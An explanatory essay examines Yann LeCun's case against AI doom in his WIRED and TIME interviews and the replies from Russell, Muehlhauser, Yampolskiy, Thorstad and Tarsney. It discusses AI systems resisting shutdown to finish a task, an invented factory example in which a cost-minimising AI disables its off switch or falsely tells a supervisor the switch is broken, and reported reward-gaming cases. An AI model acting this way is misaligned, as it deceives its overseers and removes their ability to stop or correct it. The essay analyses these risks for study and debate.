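# Yann LeCun's case against AI doom in his WIRED and TIME interviews, and the replies to it

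## The two interviews and the argument they make

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist and one of three researchers whom journalists call the "godfathers of AI". He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. This method of training many-layered neural networks is the basis of nearly all current AI. LeCun worked at Meta from 2013 to 2025, where he led the AI research laboratory and served as chief AI scientist. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company he co-founded, and still a professor at New York University, according to the author note in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026).

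Since 2023 Hinton and Bengio have warned publicly that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. LeCun thinks they are wrong, and argued so in interviews with Steven Levy (WIRED, December 2023) and Billy Perrigo (TIME, February 2024).

### What LeCun was answering

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. LeCun did not sign, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) remarked that "leaders from Meta have not signed".

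The Statement gives no probability or date, and the press release says it concerns "advanced, future AI systems", not the chatbots of 2023. Someone who thought extinction quite unlikely could still have signed it. Rejecting it outright means holding, as LeCun does, that the risk is too small to deserve a place beside pandemics and nuclear war. About two weeks later, at a Meta event in Paris, he told the BBC that talk of an existential threat was "preposterously ridiculous". Digital Trends' *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown* also reports his reason, that the fear of an AI takeover is "a projection of human nature on machines". In *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, Taylor (2023) contrasted his remark with the views of chief executives, who also had money at stake and nearly half of whom thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years.

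That autumn LeCun did sign a letter to President Biden defending open source AI, as did the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Levy's introduction in WIRED mentions both the Statement and the letter, and LeCun's responses to them are a fair summary of his position when the interviews began.

### Levy in WIRED

Levy interviewed LeCun in the autumn of 2023 and again in December, and WIRED edited the result for length and clarity. Levy's introduction calls LeCun AI's most prominent Pangloss, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists through every disaster that all is for the best. The label fits LeCun's tone better than his argument. He told TIME a few weeks later that there are "millions of ways to build AI that would be bad, dangerous, useless". He is optimistic because he expects people to find one of the designs that works.

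In the best-known passage of the WIRED interview, LeCun compared AI to the printing press. He complained to Levy that people were exploiting fear of AI and "running the risk of scaring people away from it", words that TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one* quoted at the time. He said the Catholic Church had hated the printing press because it let people read the Bible without a priest. He acknowledged that the press brought two centuries of religious conflict, but said it also brought the Enlightenment. In a note beside this, WIRED said historians might object that the Church used the press for its own purposes.

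The correction does little to weaken LeCun's argument, because a technology's benefits can outweigh its harms whether or not the Church fought it. LeCun still described the Church as reluctant in March 2024, on Lex Fridman's podcast. He added that the Ottoman Empire had banned printing in Arabic for 200 years, partly to protect a powerful guild of calligraphers. He then asked whose jobs a ban on AI would protect, which moved the comparison from safety to economics.

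A more serious problem is that the printing press comparison only works for harms that people survive. Europeans could weigh the wars of religion against the Enlightenment because Europe survived the wars. LeCun had made the same comparison in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 interview for the magazine's TIME100 AI list, and granted that for anyone who believes the risks are existential, "the trade-off is not a trade-off". He called that belief "a big jump to make". So the comparison can't show that existential risk is small, and it can guide our thinking about AI only once we have already decided that it is.

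### Perrigo in TIME

Perrigo interviewed LeCun on 26 January, after TIME (2024) had chosen him as one of four recipients of its TIME100 AI Impact Awards. The recipients were to be honoured at a gala in Dubai's Museum of the Future on 11 February. The magazine condensed and edited the conversation. Although TIME was about to give LeCun an award, Perrigo contradicted him repeatedly, and several of the best objections to LeCun's case are Perrigo's follow-up questions.

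Perrigo explained why in his newsletter after the ceremony. He called himself "personally agnostic on the question of existential risk from AI", but he expected companies to train systems with ten or a hundred times more computing power and the results to be strange. He also thought an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent, since a stupid one can do enough harm if someone deploys it badly. He therefore wanted to give LeCun's position some scrutiny.

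The newsletter reprints one stretch of the interview, which Perrigo calls "illuminating". It begins with his question about why LeCun finds existential risk preposterous, then covers the desire to dominate, the malicious programmer, and the police. The excerpt is a good choice, though it doesn't quite test the worry that led Perrigo to press LeCun, which was stupid AI in careless hands. LeCun mentions that only briefly, when he refers to AI that behaves badly "by bad design". The excerpt also stops a paragraph early and so omits a premise of his argument. In the full TIME text, LeCun goes on to describe "a long, arduous process" of building ever more powerful systems with safety guardrails, and says that none of it will happen in a day.

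### The argument, premise by premise

LeCun never sets his case out in order in either interview. Put together from both, it runs like this:

1. **Human-level AI is far off.** Human-level AI means AI that matches people across the range of mental tasks. LeCun prefers the phrase to "AGI", artificial general intelligence, because he thinks human intelligence is not general at all. He says that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, will not get there. They lack a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of one's own actions. *Both interviews.*
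2. **It will come gradually.** Researchers will pass through simpler kinds of intelligence first, something like a cat's, and will improve safety as they go. *TIME.*
3. **Intelligence brings no wish to dominate.** Some humans have that drive because evolution put it there, and a machine did not evolve as a social animal. *Both interviews, with more argument in TIME.*
4. **People set the goals and the guardrails.** A guardrail is an objective or constraint that rules out dangerous behaviour. TIME has the plain claim, "We set their goals". WIRED has the engineering proposal behind it, objective-driven AI, in which a system picks its actions by searching for those that best satisfy the objectives its builders gave it. *Both interviews.*
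5. **Better and widely shared AI will meet misuse.** LeCun wants developers to release open weights, the trained parameters of a model, so that anyone can run and alter it. The interviews call this "open source". He expects good systems to stay ahead of bad ones if progress is fast and shared. *Both interviews, with WIRED stronger on who should control AI and TIME on what to do about attackers.*

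LeCun concludes that existential risk from AI is "preposterous". He also argues, most clearly in WIRED, that governments should not regulate AI research and development, though products that use AI will have to meet their industry's existing rules.

When the WIRED interview came out, TechRadar found four claims in it: openness is good, regulating research is a mistake, AGI is not near, and AI smarter than people is welcome because it won't share human drives. The list doesn't include gradual progress, which fits the division above. TechRadar's writer also saw some irony in LeCun's warning against letting a few companies on the American West Coast control AI, since Meta is one of the biggest companies there.

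LeCun's first premise, that human-level AI is far off, gets the most attention in public argument, but it cannot support his conclusion alone. He told Levy there was no question that machines would one day be smarter than humans, and he would not say when. If he is right, the premise affects only when a disaster could happen. A disaster fifty years away would still matter, and the Statement on AI Risk was already about future systems. A long wait is useful if people spend it learning to make AI safe, and LeCun needs his other premises to argue for that.

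Those premises partly support one another. If AI systems have no urge to dominate, guardrails only have to deal with accidents and badly chosen goals. If development is gradual, engineers can find and fix a bad guardrail in a weak system before they build a strong one. But Perrigo asked what would happen if a human with the urge to dominate gave that goal to an AI. In that case, LeCun can't rely on the machine's lack of ambition or its designers' good sense, so his argument depends entirely on the premise about misuse.

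The third premise, that AI will not want power in the way some people do, has a different kind of weakness. Many of LeCun's critics never said it would. They rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that power, resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals have reason to seek them. A system could then pursue control without valuing it for its own sake. LeCun needs his fourth premise to answer this, because the risk depends on which goals people manage to build into AI.

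In TIME, Perrigo quotes LeCun's earlier remarks when he asks about the broad claim that existential risk is preposterous. LeCun himself uses the word at the end of his answer, but for a narrower scenario in which someone builds a gigantic computer, turns it on, and a minute later it takes over the world. Plenty of people who signed the Statement would agree that this is unlikely. The slower routes to catastrophe are harder to dismiss, and LeCun's claim about them is more modest. He tells Perrigo that we can imagine all kinds of catastrophe, but the question is "whether there is a way that it will go right". There may be, but it doesn't follow that every developer, under commercial pressure and in competition with the others, will take it.

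### Where else LeCun makes the case

These two interviews are not LeCun's first, longest or fullest statements on the subject. The 2023 TIME interview already has the orangutans he uses to separate intelligence from ambition, the "hard-wired" objectives, and a comparison with jet engines, which engineers made safe over decades without a general theory of safety. TIME's editors attached a note to that interview as well, pointing out that thousands of passengers died in the process.

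The longest source here is the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, which covers nearly three hours of talk. LeCun is more specific there than in the magazine interviews, and in places more candid. He expects human-level AI to take "at least a decade and probably much more". He agrees with critics that LLMs are not controllable, and rests his hopes on objective-driven AI. He says there will be no mathematical proof that a system is safe. He expects people to correct the guardrails that turn out wrong, and calls it "ridiculous" to think that getting one slightly wrong means that everyone dies. The transcript shows more plainly than either magazine interview how much his case depends on early failures being small enough to recover from.

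In the magazine interviews, Levy and especially Perrigo kept pressing LeCun after his first answer. Fridman had signed the Statement on AI Risk himself, and he did raise mass persuasion and nuclear weapons, but he mostly let the answers stand and finished by saying he hoped LeCun would never stop. The magazine interviews are shorter, but they are more useful for judging how well the argument holds up.

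LeCun's view has hardly changed since. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI becoming smart enough to threaten humanity was "complete B.S.", as TechSpot reported. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he held the same view two years later. He admitted in the 2023 TIME interview that working at Meta "colors my opinion, to some extent", but he has since left and says the same things, so defending his employer can't be the whole explanation. He still has a stake, because AMI Labs is building world models and stands to gain if LLMs turn out to be a dead end.

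Unlike the two later interviews, that 2023 interview includes LeCun's own account of why he and Hinton disagree. The first difference he gives is that Hinton thinks LLMs are smarter than LeCun thinks they are, and is more optimistic about how they might lead to human-level AI. The second is that Hinton assumes a more intelligent entity will want to take over, which LeCun thinks is simply wrong.

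## How far off human-level AI is, and how gradually it will come

LeCun bases his forecast on the view that LLMs won't reach human level, however much text and computing power companies use to train them. Many people in the industry expect that enough of both will get them there. He thinks researchers still have to invent a method that will work, and that nobody can predict when they will.

### What LLMs lack

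An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun compared this to the way a person busy with something else answers an easy question without planning the answer. When people really think, he said, they mostly settle what they mean before they find the words, so his own thinking about mathematics is much the same in French and in English.

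LeCun told Fridman that LLMs lack four abilities that intelligent beings have, or have them only in primitive form: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. On memory, he told TIME that humans and animals have a special region of the brain that serves as working memory. While discussing a RAND Corporation study of bioweapons, he told TIME that current systems "can't invent new things" and more or less regurgitate their training data.

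LeCun told Fridman that an LLM can pass the bar exam, but no AI system can learn to drive in 20 hours like a 17-year-old, or learn to load a dishwasher in one go like a ten-year-old. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who noticed that chess and calculus are easy for computers but grasping an object is hard. The paradox is a good reason not to infer human-level intelligence from exam results. But a machine that can't load a dishwasher might still be very good at writing malicious software, so its failure at household tasks is not much reassurance.

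### World models and the cat

LeCun's proposed alternative, objective-driven AI, would plan using a world model. It could try out sequences of actions inside the model and pick one that leads to its goal, even in a situation its training never covered.

The hard part is learning such a model from video. A system can assign a probability to each possible next token of text because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. If a camera pans across a room, a system may predict a wall but cannot predict the texture of the carpet. LeCun told Fridman that he and his colleagues at Meta had worked on this kind of prediction for about ten years, and he called one long-running line of attempts "a complete failure".

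His replacement is JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture. An encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a compact representation, processes both the full image and a damaged copy. A second network learns to predict the full image's representation from the damaged copy's. Because the system doesn't have to reproduce the image itself, the encoder can leave out details such as the carpet. In their 2026 conversation in the journal *Dædalus*, LeCun and Manyika discuss the danger of "collapse", in which the encoder gives the same output for every image, which makes prediction easy but useless.

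LeCun told TIME that world models learned by watching, combined with planning and perhaps a short-term memory, might open a path to "cat-level intelligence". Human-level intelligence would come later. So in early 2024 he had a research programme but no working alternative to LLMs. The slowness of his approach suggests a long wait for human-level AI only if nobody else finds a faster one.

### A four-year-old against the internet

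Perrigo wondered how far the cat comparison could go, since no cat has access to the recorded knowledge of humanity. LeCun answered with some arithmetic about how much data an LLM and a small child take in:

- **Text:** 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes. Reading it would take a person 170,000 years.
- **Vision:** 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes = about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes by the age of four.

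The child has received nearly 58 times as much data. LeCun says "50 times" because he rounds the child's total to 10¹⁵. TIME first prints the child's waking hours correctly as 16,000, but then prints 60,000 in the multiplication. That would make the ratio more than 200, and it is impossible because four years contain only about 35,000 hours. The 60,000 is probably a mishearing, since LeCun used 16,000 when he repeated the calculation to Fridman.

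Perrigo objected that the text holds the whole history of human knowledge, while the child's eyes supply only basic information about a three-dimensional world. LeCun flatly disagreed. He said most human knowledge never gets written down because people acquire it as babies, before they can speak. He calls it common sense and blames its absence for the "really stupid mistakes" LLMs make.

Fridman objected that language is already heavily compressed, so a byte of text may contain far more useful information than a byte of vision, and language alone might contain enough to build a world model. LeCun replied that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, even a simulated one, and that reality is much richer than any description of it. This may be true, but it doesn't justify his comparison of byte counts. JEPA itself depends on the idea that a good learner should throw away much of the detail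 a camera records. If so, LeCun can't also count every byte reaching the child's brain as something learned. The calculation is also hard to reconcile with the fact that children born blind, who receive little or nothing through the optic nerve, still acquire common sense through touch and hearing. It does show that a child has a large source of information that LLMs trained on text lack, but not how much of that information a machine needs.

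### What the systems of 2026 can do

LeCun's remark about invention has held up worst. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the year's results in mathematics, including formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The progress on Navier–Stokes was new, so a model could not have regurgitated it.

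Evidence against his claim about planning comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It is hard to see how a system that cannot plan could finish a job that takes an expert three working days.

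The trend looks more certain than the 27-hour figure. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Real work also seems to be messier than the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's data indicated and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam criticizes the extrapolations more than METR's measurements. The comparison includes little from Anthropic, which has released less data and may be ahead.

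METR's own results on less tidy tasks also help LeCun's case. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Designing a useful test takes some of the originality LeCun thinks current systems lack. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason for these results is how the models are trained. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

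The test most relevant to his claim about the physical world is by Kelly and colleagues at Google. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged about 86% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and close variant of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

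That fits LeCun's view, with two reservations. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it, so the test can't show how often models fail at ordinary tasks. Also, counting mugs tests vision, while LeCun's deeper claim is that LLMs don't understand how objects behave, and only 16 of the 544 questions fall under common sense and physical reasoning.

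LeCun has an explanation for the uneven results. In *Dædalus* he says a pure LLM does no search, but some systems, "which are no longer pure LLMs", produce many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best. He calls this a primitive form of the search he has in mind. He also points out that a computer can run a program or check a proof, which lets a system grade its own work. He should therefore expect the fastest progress in mathematics and coding, which is where it has come.

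But this defence makes his claim less useful for predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because a system that reasons well would no longer count as a pure LLM. Companies will build whatever works, and they have already added search and self-checking to their LLMs. The date depends on whether they can keep adding such parts until the gaps close or will have to start again from something like JEPA. The evidence so far doesn't settle this.

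### LeCun's dates and other people's

LeCun told Levy in WIRED that machines smarter than people could be years or centuries away, a range so wide that almost nothing could prove it wrong. On Fridman's podcast in March 2024, he gave a bolder estimate of at least a decade, which rules out human-level AI before 2034.

LeCun's statements in 2026 are more specific about what AI can do than about when it will do more. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that when he spoke to Levy again at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he called LLMs superhuman at translation and some coding but still saw no path through them to human level. The title is his name for people who disagree. In *Dædalus* he says he has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain, but that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" must come first. In Seoul on 12 October he said that today's AI replays the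 knowledge humanity has built up, except in mathematics and software development, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, an article for the Korean news site iNews24. He made the same general claim to TIME in 2024, without those two exceptions.

LeCun did make one dated prediction. He said at VivaTech that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center" next year, a phrase he took from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect nearly the opposite. According to Naam, both their original AI 2027 scenario and their recent update project a singularity, meaning runaway progress beyond human intelligence, fairly soon. Naam also cites influential forecasts that by next year AI systems will complete, on their own, tasks that would take people years. LeCun and these forecasters are unlikely to both be right about 2027,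 so this part of the dispute should be settled soon.

Naam thinks such forecasts go far beyond the evidence. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart predict. That supports LeCun's doubts about 2027, but it doesn't show that the wait will last the decade or more he expects.

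### Will there be a second chance?

LeCun also claims that progress will come in steps, so people can find and fix faults along the way. In Seoul he argued that because AI advances gradually across many fields, no all-powerful system will suddenly appear and rule over humanity. This is reassuring only if the steps leave enough time for repairs and people can recover from the failures that occur.

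METR's trend only partly supports LeCun on the first condition. The curve is smooth, with no sudden jump to superintelligence, but a quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, which is gradual only in the sense that the growth is continuous. The doubling time may also be shrinking. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) says that METR thinks AI probably drove much of this speed-up, but doesn't have decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

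The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disputes the second condition. He told Fridman some weeks after LeCun's appearance that permanently controlling a superintelligence is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. He said it would require writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. People can recover from a cybersecurity mistake, he argued, but would get no second chance with an existential risk.

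*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses these two men as its main example of how experts differ on existential risk. It analyzes the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently broke each guest's statements about AI risk into conclusions and premises, and a third combined their work into a set of 1,943 conclusions. Of these, 209 concerned existential risk (87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral). The models then paired optimists' arguments with pessimists' and classified the conclusions as contradictory in 82% of the 9,182 pairs.

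Within those pairs the models looked for "root" disagreements, meaning ones that don't simply follow from another disagreement. Koçak and colleagues compared the share of each type with how often that type of premise appeared in the arguments:

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
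| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Optimists and pessimists disagree disproportionately about causes and forecasts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They have three root disagreements. The first is whether AI capability will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and four lesser disagreements follow from it. The second is whether a world full of good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. The third is whether people's past record of finding countermeasures applies to risks that allow no recovery.

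The study depends heavily on the models' reading of the transcripts. About 42% of the value premises were inferred by the models rather than stated by any speaker, so the finding that people share the same values deserves some caution. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but the next step, comparing the arguments, is harder. Koçak and colleagues cite separate support from an earlier project, which brought opposing experts together for months and also traced their disagreement to causes and forecasts. The experts' views hardly converged in that time.

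LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree less about whether safety can be guaranteed than the study makes it seem. Yampolskiy says nobody can guarantee safety forever, and LeCun, who rules out a mathematical proof of safety, doesn't expect a guarantee either. He thinks people can manage without one, as they have with other technologies. At VivaTech he gave the example of email, which brought spam and scams that people then dealt with. People survived every failure of that kind and could fix it. Gradual progress would answer Yampolskiy only if the faults that could be fatal in a powerful system show up first in a weaker one, where people can survive them and recognise the danger.

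## Whether AI systems will want power and can be kept under control

LeCun expects AI systems not to resist when people try to correct their faults, because he thinks the wish for control is a product of human evolution that engineers have no reason to copy. His critics think an AI might resist even without that wish, because the correction would get in the way of its task.

### Perrigo and the orangutans

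LeCun told TIME that it is a fallacy to think an intelligent system must want to take control. He said this isn't true even of humans, since the smartest people don't want to dominate others, and world politics shows that they aren't the ones in charge. He added that many brilliant problem-solvers, himself included, have no desire to be anyone's boss, and that the desire to dominate is unrelated to intelligence. Perrigo objected that people who want to dominate do end up in power.

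LeCun was describing the typical clever person, while Perrigo was describing who ends up in charge. If companies build thousands of capable AI systems and a handful seek power, that handful could end up with it even if the rest don't want it. LeCun's argument works only if every powerful system is harmless or the harmless ones restrain the others.

LeCun then said that evolution gave some humans a drive to dominate, or at least to influence others, because humans are a social species with hierarchies. Orangutans, he said, are not social and lack the drive because it would be useless to them. Perrigo answered that this is why humans are the dominant species and orangutans are not. LeCun didn't respond to that directly, but said the point was that AI systems, however smart, "will be subservient to us".

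The orangutan is an awkward example for LeCun. Orangutans are endangered largely because people clear their forests for timber and palm oil. Most of those people want the land and have no wish to dominate orangutans. So one species can ruin another without any drive to rule it, which is close to what many of LeCun's critics fear from AI.

Finally, LeCun argued that people set an AI's goals, that building in a goal of domination would be stupid and useless, and that nobody would buy the result. He seems right that nobody would buy a machine that orders its owner around. But customers do pay for AI that keeps working when it meets an obstacle, and that persistence becomes dangerous when the obstacle is a security barrier or a person who wants the machine to stop.

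### Paperclips and brakes

In WIRED, Levy asked LeCun about the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, a very capable AI is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. LeCun answered that building such a system without guardrails would be stupid, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes.

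LeCun had used the car analogy years before. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes a Facebook post in which LeCun said that a robot takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes" at once. The car in that version also lacked safety belts, and its driver couldn't turn the engine off. LeCun left out the belts when he spoke to Levy, which probably made the analogy stronger, since carmakers sold cars without them for decades.

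The comparison works for dangers as obvious as missing brakes. Every driver needs to stop, and a manufacturer can test the brakes before it sells the car. But the builder in the paperclip story thinks he has specified everything that matters, and learns what he forgot only when the machine is running.

### Power as a means to something else

Muehlhauser had been executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that was among the first to work on AI risk. He agreed with LeCun that any such danger was probably decades away, and complained that LeCun presented this as a disagreement. He mainly objected that LeCun was arguing against malevolent AI, which nobody he knew was worried about. The people he knew were worried about instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI could harm people while gathering power or resources for a different goal, without any ill will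 toward them.

Muehlhauser also quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who explains the danger in terms of optimization. When a system's objective depends on only some of the world's variables, the system will often push the others to extreme values if that improves its score even slightly. If people care about one of those other variables, the solution that scores best may be terrible for them. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

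The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the objection from evolution often fails to address this argument. Explaining where the human lust for power came from can show that a machine need not share it, but not that power would be useless to the machine.

In a 2019 Facebook debate with LeCun, Russell argued that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. In his view, the robot needs only that goal and enough intelligence to see what would stop it from achieving the goal, not a survival instinct or a desire for power.

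LeCun replied that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. He said people would have to be extremely stupid to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. They would also have to be incompetent not to keep a way of adding new terms to the objective when the machine misbehaved, which he compared to what societies do to people through education and law. He added that even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, and that a second AI built only to defeat it would win. He had also made that last point in the 2016 post, but said there that it was not really serious.

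He is right that a goal with a clear end, such as fetching coffee, gives a machine less reason to protect itself than a goal without one. But the robot can still do harm before the coffee arrives, and companies increasingly want agents that work on long tasks. His most important reply is the proposal to add new terms. It assumes that people will notice the fault in time and that the machine will let them fix it, and Russell's argument gives a reason to doubt the second assumption.

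### Does almost any goal lead to a takeover?

Philosophers have since examined how much instrumental convergence really predicts. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that its defenders slide between three claims:

- **Goal realization:** things like power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue those things.
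- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

An argument for existential risk needs the last claim, and Thorstad thinks the usual arguments support only weaker ones. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An AI with several goals might hold back for similar reasons.

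Some researchers have tried to prove that agents will seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which defines the power an agent has in a state *s* as:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the most reward the agent can collect over time from that state, and R is the reward for the state itself, which the formula subtracts so that only the future counts. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards matter, and E is an average over the rewards the agent might have. Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options tend to have more power. If *s* offers a copy of every option that another state offers, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among states favour *s* as favour the other. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so most shufflings give an agent no reason to choose being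 switched off.

Thorstad replies by imagining that the single "off" state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland has the most options, so by the same reasoning most agents should go there and stay. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. If they wouldn't, because a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, we can't predict much about what an agent will do from the number of states.

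This is a strong objection to the theorem, but it doesn't apply to Russell's coffee robot, because Russell didn't count possible goals. He took one ordinary goal and showed that being switched off would frustrate it, and an offer to count sheep would frustrate it as well.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the thesis. He imagines an agent with randomly chosen preferences and treats power as the range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes, that it can bring about. If one option allows everything that another does and more, the agent is at least as likely to choose it. But often each of two options allows something the other doesn't, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power could then predict the choice without some knowledge of what the agent wants.

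His proof is easy to follow with four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome is certain to avoid it under the first option, and has a 5/6 chance under the second. An agent that cares about getting only one outcome has a 1/3 chance under the first option and 1/2 under the second. Which option gives an agent more useful power therefore depends on what it wants.

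The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind can do better than that, whatever it wants, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict more about AI systems with a good chance of getting such power than about systems in a world like today's, where even the strongest have no realistic chance of it and trying to get it is risky.

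That weakens LeCun's comparison with clever people. A brilliant scientist who doesn't want to be the boss has to weigh a small chance of modest power against years of meetings and the loss of a quiet life. Her choice is weak evidence of what an agent that could take control easily would do. But Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he says their makers might manage to give them goals that rule out seizing power. Both philosophers leave LeCun a possible defence, which depends on his claim to Perrigo that "We set their goals".

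### How objective-driven AI would set them

LeCun's proposed way of doing this is objective-driven AI, which gives a cost to the outcome that its world model predicts for each plan. The task cost is high if the plan does the job badly, and each guardrail adds a further cost if the plan breaks a rule. The system then searches for the plan with the lowest total:

total cost = task cost + guardrail costs

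LeCun told Levy that such a system can produce only what satisfies its objectives. This would be a real advantage over LLMs. Training makes an LLM less likely to give a dangerous answer, but nothing in its basic design checks each answer against a rule before the user sees it. LeCun's criticism of LLMs on this point has softened a little. In 2024 he agreed with critics that LLMs are not controllable, but in Seoul in October 2026, according to 박, he said developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers.

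In an invented example of how the design works and how it could fail, an AI running a factory has to finish an order quickly. Its only guardrail is a penalty of 100 for harming someone.

| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: run the machines normally | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B: run them at a speed that injures a worker | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| C: disable the off switch so nobody can interrupt the work | 2 | 0 | 2 |

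The system rejects B, as its designers intended, and picks C, though it has no wish to dominate anyone. The off switch is one of Russell's unconstrained variables because nobody set a penalty for disabling it, and disabling it saves time.

The engineers can make the kind of correction LeCun has in mind by adding a penalty of 100 for disabling the switch. C now has a cost of 102, so the system chooses A. But suppose a plan D, with a cost of 3, has the system tell the supervisor that the switch is broken. D breaks neither rule and has a lower cost than A, so the system chooses D. A broader guardrail against reducing people's control would cover both C and D, but someone would have to define control precisely enough for a computer to measure it.

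The guardrails also depend on the world model, because even a perfect rule can't prevent harm that the model fails to predict. If the model doesn't predict the injury in plan B, the system calculates a cost of 1 and chooses B.

Real systems have exploited gaps like these. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such cases are weak evidence about advanced AI, because the agents were very simple and modern language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cancer cure faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

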